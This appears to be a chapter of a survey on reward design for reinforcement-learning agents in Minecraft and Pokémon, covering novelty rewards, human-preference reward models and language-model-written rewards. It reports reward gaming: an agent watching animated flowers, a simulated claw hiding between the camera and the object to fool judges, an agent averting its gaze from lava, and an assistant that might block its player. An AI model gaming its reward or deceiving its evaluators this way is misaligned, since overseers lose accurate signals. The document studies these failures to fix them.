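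In another version, the agent earned a large reward for reaching a line of diamond blocks on the far side of the monsters. It learned to wait at the back until the monsters came towards it, then run through the gaps they had left. Anyone who watched only the first few seconds might have thought it was hiding, so watching whole episodes before making a diagnosis is useful.

*Training an RL Agent for 2D Minecraft* describes Vlasenko's one-person project with a turn-based survival game. The agent earned 1 point for each turn it survived, 20 for killing a zombie and 50 for mining a diamond, plus a bonus the first time it did something new, such as crafting a particular item. It learned to fight with a sword and bow, save potions for emergencies, and eat to recover health, and it came to play better than Vlasenko. The agent had a reason to fight because killing one zombie was worth as much as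 surviving 20 quiet turns. Hiding may also have been a poor option, because one type of monster blows up walls when it can't find a short path to the player.

Vlasenko found that an agent could fail for reasons unrelated to the reward amounts. The agent never learned to play when its neural network received raw values such as game time and position, and rescaling them fixed the problem. Vlasenko also tried restarting episodes from saved milestones, but this stopped being useful once training was going well. Starting near a reward may therefore be more useful for diagnosing a stuck agent than for speeding up one that is already learning.

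This is weak evidence about reward design. The students do not report repeated runs, and their 200-step episodes last a tiny fraction of a normal game. Vlasenko compared many training settings but did not vary the points for surviving or killing. Neither the students nor Vlasenko reports what a scripted hiding policy would have scored, so we can only guess that the agents kept moving because they had no safe place to stop.

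## Getting an agent to explore

An agent can stay active without going anywhere new. For example, the Pokémon agent that Pleines and colleagues trained without a reward for visiting new places hardly left its home town. The two main solutions are to add a novelty reward, which the agent earns by reaching states it has not seen before, or to start from a policy that has already learned to move around the world by imitating people.

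### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward counts how often the agent has been in each state and pays less on each return. A common formula is:

r = β/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β scales the reward. With β at 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. An agent that stands in one place for 10,000 steps earns about 199 in total, while an agent that reaches a new place on every step earns 10,000. A cruder version rewards only the first visit, as the chunk and biome rewards in the Minecraft survival experiment did.

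The designer also has to decide when to reset the counts. If they reset every episode, the reward never fades over training, and the agent can earn it by exploring the same region each time. If they carry over between episodes, the reward fades as the agent covers the map, and eventually only the other rewards matter. But Minecraft agents usually start each episode in a new world, where a count of map positions from the last world is no longer useful. The designer would have to count something that recurs across worlds, such as types of terrain.

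The novelty reward must also be scaled to the other rewards. The standard Pokémon agent saw 4,275 map locations and completed about 52 story events worth 2 points each. If every new location had earned 0.05 points, the agent would have received about 214 points for exploring and 104 for the story. An agent might then score higher by exploring the whole map than by advancing the story.

Counting visits fails when the state is an image. Two views of the same field almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every count would be 1 and nearly every step would earn the full reward. The program needs a way to determine which images are similar enough to treat as the same place.

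### Rewarding prediction errors

Another approach is to train a model to predict what the agent will see next, and to reward the agent when the model is wrong:

r = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here f(sₜ, aₜ) is the model's prediction from the current state and action, and sₜ₊₁ is what actually happened. The double bars and the square mean squaring each difference between the two and adding the results. The model learns from the agent's experience, so familiar situations become predictable and stop earning reward. This is roughly the reverse of the surprise-minimizing reward in the previous section.

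Random events cause trouble because the model can never learn to predict them. Suppose the game flips a coin and shows 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way. If the reward is the squared error, the agent earns 0.25 on every flip, no matter how many it has watched.

Random network distillation avoids this particular problem by not predicting the future at all. It uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent encounters. The reward is the difference between the two outputs:

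r = ‖g(s) − h(s)‖²

In this formula, h is the fixed network and g is the one that learns. The learning network becomes accurate for observations like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so its error works as a rough visit count for images. Heads and tails both become familiar after a few flips, and the reward for seeing them fades towards zero. But under this method too, an agent can keep earning reward by watching a screen that keeps showing images unlike any before.

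### The Pokémon agent that watched the flowers

Peter Whidden, who later worked with Pleines and colleagues on their Pokémon agent, ran into this problem in an earlier project to train an agent on Pokémon Red. Whidden's own account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, explains that the first reward function paid for new screens. After each step, the program did the following:

1. It shrank the current screen to a smaller image.
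2. It searched a collection of earlier screens for the closest matches, a technique known as nearest-neighbour search.
3. If no earlier screen was within a set distance, it paid a reward and added the new screen to the collection.

At first this worked well. The agent quickly left the room where the game begins and got outside. Then it stopped in one part of the starting town. Whidden looked at that area and found animated water and flowers, and people walking around.

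Together, these moving elements kept producing screens that the program counted as new. If three people could each stand in 20 places, they would allow 8,000 arrangements. Whidden concluded that watching the flowers and waves satisfied the objective better than traveling did, which would mean the agent had learned to game its reward.

The fix was to raise the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from earlier ones to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. The animations change only part of the picture, whereas walking shifts the whole view, so a threshold between the two can separate them. But small changes can also be important, and a high threshold might give the agent no reward for opening a door.

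Even with this repair, progress was slow. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that the agent had still not found the second gym after 50,000 hours of play. Each training session covered two hours of game time in about six minutes, and Whidden ran 40 at once, so the agent played about 800 hours for every real hour. The later agent by Pleines and colleagues reached Cerulean City, where the second gym is.

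Whidden's project is also known for an agent that had trouble with Pokémon Centers, where players heal their creatures and can store them on a computer called the PC. Viewers commenting on the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* describe a "traumatic experience" with the PC, though Whidden's account in Dharna and colleagues does not mention it. A likely explanation is that part of the reward depended on the total level of the creatures in the agent's party. Storing a level-12 creature would then lower that total by 12, and training would discourage whatever the agent had just done, including entering the building. If so, a designer could prevent the problem by counting stored creatures as well, or by rewarding only increases beyond the highest total so far.

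### Why the noisy-TV problem is hard to remove

Researchers call the flower-watching behaviour an example of the noisy-TV problem, named after an imaginary agent that finds a television showing random pictures and never leaves it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap in Pokémon required the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game, and an agent that observed raw pixels.

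The agent would therefore have avoided this trap if its observations had shown only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and colour. But Dharna and colleagues warn that a new kind of observation may create a similar problem. For example, if a Minecraft program ignores the picture and rewards new combinations of items in the inventory, an agent could earn reward by standing still and throwing away one item after another. If the program rewards new map positions instead, the agent can still earn plenty of reward by walking up and down an empty desert.

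The flowers were also easy to identify as the cause, but Dharna and colleagues expect causes to be harder to identify in more complex settings. Minecraft already has less obvious sources of novelty, such as rain, wandering animals and the changing colours of the whole landscape at sunset. An agent rewarded for new screens could therefore earn some reward just by waiting for evening.

One easy check is to write two scripts, one that stands still in the game's busiest scene and one that walks steadily in one direction, and compare their novelty rewards over a full episode. If standing still earns nearly as much as walking, the designer should change the threshold or the observations before training.

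Novelty rewards can also apply to what the agent does instead of where it goes. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a program searched for as many different ways of walking as possible and classified them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. They assumed that a value near zero for both feet was impossible, but the robot immediately fell over and used its hips to push itself along, keeping its feet in the air. This is a success for a researcher collecting unusual movements, but someone who wants the robot to walk would need to add a rule against falling.

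### Keeping what the agent learned from people

A novelty reward reinforces an agent for finding something new, but the agent still has to find it by trial and error. An agent that has learned from human play already tends to do things that lead to new items or places, such as chopping trees and entering caves.

OpenAI's VPT first learned to play Minecraft by imitating people. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out which keys a player had pressed from the frames before and after. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, then trained the VPT foundation model to imitate the players in those videos.

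While the agent is learning to earn reward for logs, training can overwrite skills it will need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Baker and colleagues used the penalty mentioned earlier, for moving too far from the pretrained policy, to prevent this. Its formula is:

penalty = ρ × Σ π₀(a) ln[π₀(a)/π(a)]

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the pretrained policy chooses action a, and π(a) is the probability that the current policy does. The sum over all actions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty. It started at 0.2, and the program multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended at about 0.027.

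This penalty replaced the entropy bonus, a common aid to exploration that rewards an agent for keeping its actions random. Baker and colleagues argue that random actions are a poor way to explore when there are many possible actions and few rewards. Copying people is a better default when the agent doesn't know which action is best. Their agent that began with random settings was trained with an entropy bonus and never learned to collect logs reliably.

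To test the penalty, the researchers also trained the early-game model without it. Progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already get before reinforcement learning began. With the penalty, the agent learned to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is very large, and the researchers had tried five learning rates for the version without the penalty and kept the best.

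In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues found that a policy trained on human play can explore on request. They gave a version of VPT the captions that accompanied some of the videos, so that it could associate players' words with their actions. Given the instruction "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water", the agent travelled significantly farther from its starting point in five minutes than with most other instructions, without any reward for distance. However, the researchers considered this kind of control too weak to be practically useful.

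### Exploring inside a learned simulation

Dreamer 4 practises only in its learned simulation, and Hafner and colleagues start each practice run from a moment in the human recordings. This removes much of the exploration problem, because the agent can practise mining a diamond without first having to find one. In the real game, it succeeds at making iron pickaxes 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation-only agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3.

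Dreamer 4 also penalizes the agent for leaving its pretrained policy, with a coefficient of 0.3, but it swaps the two policies in the formula. The table shows the effect for a choice between two actions, without the coefficient.

| Change from the pretrained policy | VPT's version | Dreamer 4's version |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of an action falls from 10% to 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| The probability of an action rises from 0.1% to 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

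VPT's version penalizes an agent relatively heavily for giving up something people do, which helps preserve skills it will need later. Dreamer 4's version penalizes an agent much more heavily for starting to do something people almost never do. Hafner and colleagues chose it to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour.

The penalty makes sense for an agent that practises in a simulation, because the simulation may be wrong about situations missing from the recordings. Dharna and colleagues describe an earlier agent that trained inside a learned version of the shooter Doom. It found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which would not have worked in the real game. The penalty makes such exploits less likely, but it also discourages good strategies that no human player in the recordings used.

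### Following a goal image or a video plan

Pan-4B, a 2026 Minecraft model from the company Pantograph, receives its goal as an image. Alex, a Pantograph founder, wrote on Hacker News that the model had learned to explore in search of what the image shows and could attempt new tasks without a hand-written reward for each. People did not have to select the training images by hand. Alex also said the model was much less consistent than ordinary scripted game characters, though capable of more varied behaviour, but gave no success rates.

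Mirror, the agent introduced earlier that learns from a video model's plans, shows most clearly how human footage can guide exploration. Ryu and colleagues describe what happens when the agent reaches a step it has never performed, such as breaking its first block:

1. The video model generates frames in which the block breaks.
2. The second model, which turns frames into key presses, does not yet know which keys to use, so the block stays where it is.
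3. The video model plans again from the current view and generates much the same frames, which keeps the agent in front of the block.
4. Random variation in the agent's actions eventually includes the right keys, and the block breaks.
5. The second model trains on what happened, so the agent can break blocks more easily in later episodes.

An agent that explored at random would have to find the whole sequence of actions leading to the block by chance before it could try to break it. Mirror relies on chance only for the step it has not yet learned. The random variation also changes slowly, so the agent tends to hold a button down for a while, which it must do to gather a log.

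After 140 hours of practice, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of test episodes under DreamerV3's rules, against 1.7% for DreamerV3 after the same number of steps. DreamerV3 had the advantages of item rewards and simplified controls. On a separate task, finding a cave, Mirror succeeded in 82% of tests after five hours of practice, compared with 27% for a version of VPT trained by imitation and 95% for people.

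Mirror did not find diamonds through its own practice. To learn why, Ryu and colleagues replaced the video model with a VPT agent that played ahead in a copy of the game, and showed Mirror only the resulting frames. With these plans, Mirror obtained diamonds after about 80 hours of practice, so the main obstacle had evidently been the quality of the video model's plans. An unskilled agent gets into situations that human players rarely face, and the video model had little footage to help it recover. Only 9.5 hours covered the diamond step, compared with 126 for collecting logs. The VPT agent had itself learned from a reward function, however, so the experiment does not show that Mirror can reach diamonds without one.

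These methods need different things from people:

| Agent | Video of human play | Recorded human actions | How people specify the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | A reward for each of 15 kinds of item |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | The same 2,541 hours | 20 rewarded tasks and an order for the prompts |
| Pan-4B | About 500,000 hours | About 2,000 hours | A goal image |
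| Mirror, learning by practice | 2,946 hours | None for training its action model | 16 subgoals and rules for choosing the next one |

Less recorded action data would probably be enough. Baker and colleagues found that 100 hours was enough to train a good model for labelling videos, at a cost of about $2,000. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer 4's simulation responded to actions almost as accurately with 100 hours of recorded actions as with the full set, though they did not train a diamond-seeking agent on the smaller amount.

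Mirror has no reward function, but its designers still guided it toward a diamond. They used logs of human play to mark where each subgoal occurred in the videos, and wrote rules that chose the next subgoal based on the agent's inventory. During training, they ended episodes when the agent missed generous deadlines for getting certain items, and started some episodes from saved worlds in which the agent already had a stone pickaxe. The video model could manage tasks of three to five minutes without subgoals, but not the hour-long search for a diamond.

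## Getting an agent to build when no simple rule can score the result

An agent can explore a whole world without building anything. Most reward functions give it less for building than for spending the same effort on something else. Rewarding construction directly requires a rule for what counts as a good building, and that rule is hard to write.

### Why building rarely pays

Building costs time and materials now and brings a benefit later, if at all. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each item it picks up and finds one every 50 steps, or 0.02 points per step on average. It could stop for 600 steps (30 seconds) to build a shelter. Without a shelter, it has a 50% chance of dying when monsters arrive, and with one it is safe. The cost is the collecting it gives up:

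cost = 0.02 × (1 − γ⁶⁰⁰)/(1 − γ)

The benefit is half of what the agent would lose by dying, discounted by the N steps until the monsters arrive:

benefit = 0.5 × γᴺ × (V + D)

As before, D is the death penalty and V is the value of the life that death would cut short, here 0.02/(1 − γ). The example ignores later nights and the time the agent spends waiting inside.

| Discount factor | Death penalty | Cost of building | Benefit if monsters arrive as the agent finishes | Benefit if monsters arrive ten minutes after it starts |
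|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.00006 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 9.0 | 32.9 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9999 | 0 | 11.6 | 94.2 | 30.1 |

In the first row, the agent never gains by building, even just before the monsters arrive. The agent described earlier that collected items and built no shelter was probably in a similar position. In the second row, the agent gains by building only if the monsters are less than about 95 seconds away. Only the agent in the third row has a reason to build in the morning.

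Even that agent has little reason to build a house, so a designer who wants houses has to reward them. Digging a hole takes about three seconds, which loses the agent 1.2 points with a discount factor of 0.999, and a covered hole may be just as safe as a house.

### Paying for blocks and paying for a blueprint

The simplest rule is to reward the agent for each block it places, but the agent can then earn reward by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block. Counting only the blocks still in place at the end prevents this, but a heap of 180 blocks would still score as well as a house with the same number.

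In *BEDD*, a 2023 dataset of Minecraft play, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues used right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks people placed, and counted around 180 clicks per attempt at building a house. They suggest tracking such counts during training, since an agent that places no blocks has certainly not built a house, but they warn that an agent could easily exploit the counts if they were used as a reward.

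The problem becomes much easier if the designer has a blueprint. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a simplified version of Minecraft with a building area of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Their reward was:

r = d(s) − d(s′)

Here d(s) is the number of blocks the agent must place or break to turn the current structure into the blueprint, and d(s′) is that count after the next action. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block and breaking it again earns nothing overall.

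With this reward and a visible blueprint, the standard algorithm PPO learned to complete 79% of a house in three minutes and nearly all of it in twenty. People completed 25% and 95% in the same times. The agent had an advantage because it chose positions and block types directly, without a mouse. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in specifying what to build. A blueprint is also a very strict definition of a good house, because a good house built one block to the left would score badly.

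### The BASALT tasks

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest for goals that are hard to put into a rule. The contest has four tasks, each with a short English description and no reward function. The last column gives the average length of people's attempts in BEDD.

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Average human attempt |
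|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Get inside a natural cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, without harming the village, then give a tour | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

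A program with access to the game's data could count the animals in a pen, but it would have much more trouble judging whether something is "beautiful" or "in the style of the village". A blueprint would not help score the house either, because under the instructions, a house that differs slightly from the existing ones is better than an exact copy.

Shah and colleagues chose an open world because agents in simpler games can often do well without a reward that specifies the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even agents rewarded only for curiosity tend to score well. They also cite a simulated hopping robot that reached about a third of expert performance with a constant reward, because much of the task was staying upright. In Minecraft, an agent can survive for a long time and explore widely without ever building a house.

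A human judge watches videos of two attempts at the same task in the same world and chooses the better one or calls a draw. Comparing two attempts is easier than scoring one, because it is hard to put a number on a half-built house by itself. *BEDD* lists the questions that judges also answered about each pair of houses, including which had the better location, which better matched the village's style, and whether either player had harmed the village. The judges had to pass a Minecraft quiz and justify each choice in at least 100 characters.

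A rating system called TrueSkill then turns the choices into a score for each agent. It works somewhat like a chess rating, but it also estimates how uncertain each score is.

### How far agents fell short of people

BEDD contains 26 million image-action pairs, each a game frame with the keys and mouse movements that went with it. They come from nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, about 361 hours in all. The dataset also has over 3,000 comparisons by 65 judges of 15 programs and two expert players from the 2022 competition.

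The recordings' success labels are sometimes wrong because the dataset counts an attempt as successful if the player ended it by hand, without dying or running out of time. One cave search that ended in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick, counts as a success. Another player built a waterfall but was marked as failing because they looked at it until time ran out. Such cases make up less than 1% of the recordings.

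Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the ratings for each task, rescaled so that the average is zero:

| Player | Average over four tasks | Village house |
|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| Expert player 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| VPT trained further to imitate the recordings | −0.32 | −0.42 |
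| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.16 |

GoUp was far ahead of the other teams on the house-building task, but its agent had not learned to build. A trained image classifier found flat ground, and a hand-written script put up the pillars, walls and doors. On the waterfall task, GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but judges rated its locations and pictures much lower than people's, a difference that a reward for simply making a waterfall would not have measured.

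These ratings date from 2022 and are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now, but the cost of judging is still a problem. The organizers spent $14,849 on the comparisons, or almost $5 for each one they kept, and each comparison took a judge about five minutes on average. At that price, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $490,000. Designers can replace some judges with AI models such as MineCLIP, which the next section covers, or train a reward model on a small number of human choices.

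### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the standard method. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the game and learns to maximize the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
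3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.

The reward model gives each step of a clip a number. If the numbers in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

P = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the first clip's total is 3 and the second's is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices more likely under this formula. If the person preferred the second clip, training would lower the model's numbers for the first and raise those for the second. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice doesn't distort the model too much.

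The method needs little human time. Clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. In one set of experiments, 700 comparisons were enough to train agents on simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, made by one person in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

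A house is harder to judge from two-second clips, which might show an agent placing only three blocks. The BASALT judges instead watched whole attempts and took over six minutes per pair of houses. At that rate, 700 comparisons would take about 73 hours. Showing judges pictures of the finished buildings would be faster, but it would hide any damage the agent did to the village along the way.

Two teams in the 2022 competition tried to combine human comparisons with VPT. Both scored slightly below the imitation baseline overall, at −0.36 and −0.38, and slightly above it on the house-building task. These results are weak evidence against the method because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics card for all four tasks.

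Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to average zero. Anyone who tries their method in Minecraft should check that this rescaling doesn't make dying worthwhile for the agent, as a time penalty can.

### The claw that only appeared to grasp

A reward model can be no better than the judgments it learns from. In one of OpenAI's experiments, people watched a simulated robot on a screen and judged its attempts to pick up an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from only one angle.

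The reward model had correctly learned what the judges preferred, but the judges were mistaken about what they saw, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

An agent can game the judging of buildings in many similar ways. The BASALT house task ends with a tour in which the agent controls the camera, so it could earn good judgments for a house with no floor or an interior full of dirt by hiding these flaws. The program should choose the viewpoints itself, include some from inside, and vary them between episodes.

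### Testing what a structure does

Another approach is to use the structure and see whether it works. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, did this with circuits made of redstone, Minecraft's equivalent of electrical wiring. In the simplest of their five types of task, the agent has to build a circuit that lights a set of lamps at the same moment. A program then checks the result:

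1. It presses the button.
2. It records whether each lamp is on or off at every tick, a twentieth of a second.
3. It passes the circuit if every lamp comes on and no two lamps come on more than one tick apart.

The easiest level has 4 lamps and the hardest has 64. More lamps require new ideas as well as more blocks. A redstone signal dies out after 15 blocks, so large circuits need repeaters, which restore the signal but delay it and pass it in only one direction.

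Zhou and colleagues tested language-model agents, each with up to 50 button presses per task. They then added hints that named a missing topic, such as signal decay, without explaining it. Finally they added a second agent that ran controlled experiments and wrote down what it found. The table gives success rates across 25 tasks for four of the eight models:

| Model | No help | Hints | Hints and experiments |
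|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

No model solved a task at the hardest level, even with all the help. Newer models have replaced them, so the scores matter less here than the method of checking.

Some of the failed circuits looked correct. In one 32-lamp circuit, repeaters facing the wrong way cut off 24 of the lamps. A person comparing pictures could easily miss this, but pressing the button reveals it immediately.

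The researchers used their checks only to grade agents, but a designer could also use such a check as a reward. The reward would be sparse, since a circuit that lights 63 of 64 lamps would get no reward. Rewarding the fraction of lamps lit would give the agent more to learn from, as long as a complete circuit still got a much larger reward than a partial one.

Similar tests could work for other structures. To test a shelter, a program could put the character inside at night, release zombies outside and measure the character's health in the morning. To test a pen, the program could leave two animals inside for several minutes and count how many remain.

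A covered hole would pass the shelter test, so a designer who wants a house needs further requirements. Zhou and colleagues also had to add requirements, including a limited building area, a list of permitted blocks and, for one type of task, a particular wiring layout. For a village house, a designer could sensibly test for walls, a roof and a usable door, then ask people to compare only the houses that pass.

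### Helping a player whose plan is hidden

Sometimes a human player already knows what to build. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a player build a house when only the player can see the plan. Their game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the player does.

The player and the assistant share the blueprint reward described above, which gives 1 point for each correct action by either of them and −1 for each incorrect one. If the assistant has a probability p of being right about a block, placing it earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should place only blocks it is more than 50% sure of. Early in training it is nearly always wrong, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO "converges to building little to nothing". This resembles the hill-climbing car that learned to stand still before it had found the goal.

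Researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which makes the reward less noisy, and adding a training term that encouraged it to place correct blocks. Together, these changes helped a little. But the researchers warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

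The more successful method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on it. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the player will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions before it chooses one. The block-predicting part trains on the true blueprint after each practice episode, so it can learn what houses look like even when the assistant built nothing.

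The researchers tested each assistant with a simulated player on houses it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Its responses to corrections impressed players. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

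The method still needed a collection of house blueprints for training, and using it requires a player with a plan, so it would not help a designer who wants an agent to decide for itself what to build.

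## Using AI models to write or score rewards

Designers can use a language model to write the program that calculates the reward, or use a model to score the agent's behavior directly. A program runs quickly, and people can read and correct it, but it can only reward what the game's data record. A scoring model can judge things that are hard to put into code, such as whether a video shows someone shearing a sheep, but its mistakes are harder to find because its rule is inside a neural network rather than in readable code.

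### A language model that writes the code

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for Minecraft. Their system has three components, each of which is GPT-4 with different instructions:

1. The Reward Designer receives a description of the task, the game and the available data, and writes a reward function in Python. It explains its reasoning in comments at the top.
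2. The Reward Critic checks whether the code matches that reasoning and makes sense in Minecraft. If not, the Reward Designer revises it, up to three times.
3. After an agent has trained on the reward function, the Trajectory Analyzer reads records of ten failed runs and suggests why they failed. The Reward Designer then writes a new version.

The reward function can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and all its past positions. It can also store information between steps. For example, when the task was to reach a tree, it stored the distance to the tree and rewarded the agent for getting closer.

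The Reward Critic catches errors that don't crash the program. In an example from Li and colleagues, the Reward Designer adds a penalty for lava but calls the block "magma". The code runs, but no block matches that name, so the agent never receives the penalty.

GPT-4 chooses only whether each reward is positive, negative or zero, and a fixed formula sets the size:

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

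The sparse part covers success and disasters such as death, and the dense part covers progress along the way. The function sgn maps positive numbers to 1, negative numbers to −1, and zero to 0.

With this formula, the language model doesn't have to tune amounts, but the trade-offs described earlier remain. The discount factor was 0.99, so losing 0.1 on each of 11 steps lowers the return slightly more than losing 1 for dying. An agent that earned 0.1 on every step forever would get a return of 10, ten times the reward for success. A designer who uses this formula should still compare the returns from dying, stalling and succeeding.

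### Three revisions to avoid lava

In the main example, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has 60,000 steps to get within two blocks of diamond ore. Lava is common at this depth. The first reward function encouraged the agent to move and penalized it for losing health.

The agent learned to earn the movement reward by going back and forth, like the agent that paced in front of a tree. The Trajectory Analyzer detected this, and the Reward Designer changed the code to favour places the agent had not visited.

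In the next round, the Trajectory Analyzer found that agents were dying in lava. The penalty for losing health had not taught them to stay away, probably because it came only once they were already burning. The Reward Designer added a penalty for keeping lava in view.

The agent then learned to look up or down so that the lava left the screen. This avoided the penalty but also stopped the agent from exploring. In the third revision, the Reward Designer added a limit on how far the agent could look up or down. After that, when the agent uncovered lava, it turned left or right and kept digging in a safer direction.

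The second revision had penalized the agent for seeing lava, but the danger was in being close to it. Another possible fix would have been to store the lava's position and penalize the agent for approaching it, whichever way the agent was facing.

The Trajectory Analyzer read at most the last 32 steps of each failed run, or 1.6 seconds of play. That is enough to show an agent walking into lava, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss slower failures, such as circling lava or never reaching new areas.

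### How well the written rewards worked

Li and colleagues compared their system with other rewards on three tasks. Every agent trained by reinforcement learning started from a policy that had learned by imitation. The recordings it imitated, about 153 hours of play, came from GITM, an earlier Minecraft agent that relies on hand-written scripts. The table gives success rates:

| Method | Find diamond ore | Reach a tree on a plain | Reach a cow on a plain |
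|---|---|---|---|
| Simple script | 18.6% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Reward for unfamiliar situations | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| Reward for repeating past successes | 39.7% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| MineCLIP score (explained below) | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

On the diamond task, Auto MC-Reward raised the agent's rate of escaping lava encounters from 47% to 70%. The agent still died in 45% of runs, down from 56%. A low death rate can be a sign of failure, however. The agent rewarded only for success died in 1.5% of runs because it often got stuck in one place and never met any lava.

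Training lasted just 256,000 frames, about as long as four full diamond searches, so an agent rewarded only for success had little chance to learn. The results show which rewards help when training is short, and the gaps might be smaller after longer training.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on the diamond task:

| Components used | Success | Escapes from lava |
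|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 38.9% | 46.8% |
| Reward Designer | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| Reward Designer and Critic | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| Reward Designer and Trajectory Analyzer | 43.1% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Training on GPT-4's unreviewed first draft of the reward function left the agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from revising that function's code after seeing how agents failed. A designer who asks a language model for a reward function should therefore plan for several training runs.

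Li and colleagues then used the method on four of the steps from an empty inventory to a diamond. In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 36.5%. On plains, where trees are rare, it rose from zero to 28.1%.

They also compared language models on the lava case, testing whether each could identify lava as the cause of failure and add a penalty for it. The smaller Mistral Medium did better than GPT-4. The test covered only one type of failure, and much stronger models have since replaced both, so the result is a poor guide to which model to use now. It does suggest that this kind of work does not always need the largest model. Cost is a minor concern because the system calls the language model only a few times per training run, not at every step.

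### Scoring video against a description

A scoring model can reward an agent without any game data. The best-known example for Minecraft is MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained on YouTube videos. It builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a caption. MineCLIP does the same for short videos:

1. One neural network turns a written goal, such as "shear a sheep", into a list of numbers.
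2. Another network turns each of the agent's latest 16 frames into a list of numbers, then combines them into a single list.
3. The program calculates how closely the two lists match and uses the result as a reward.

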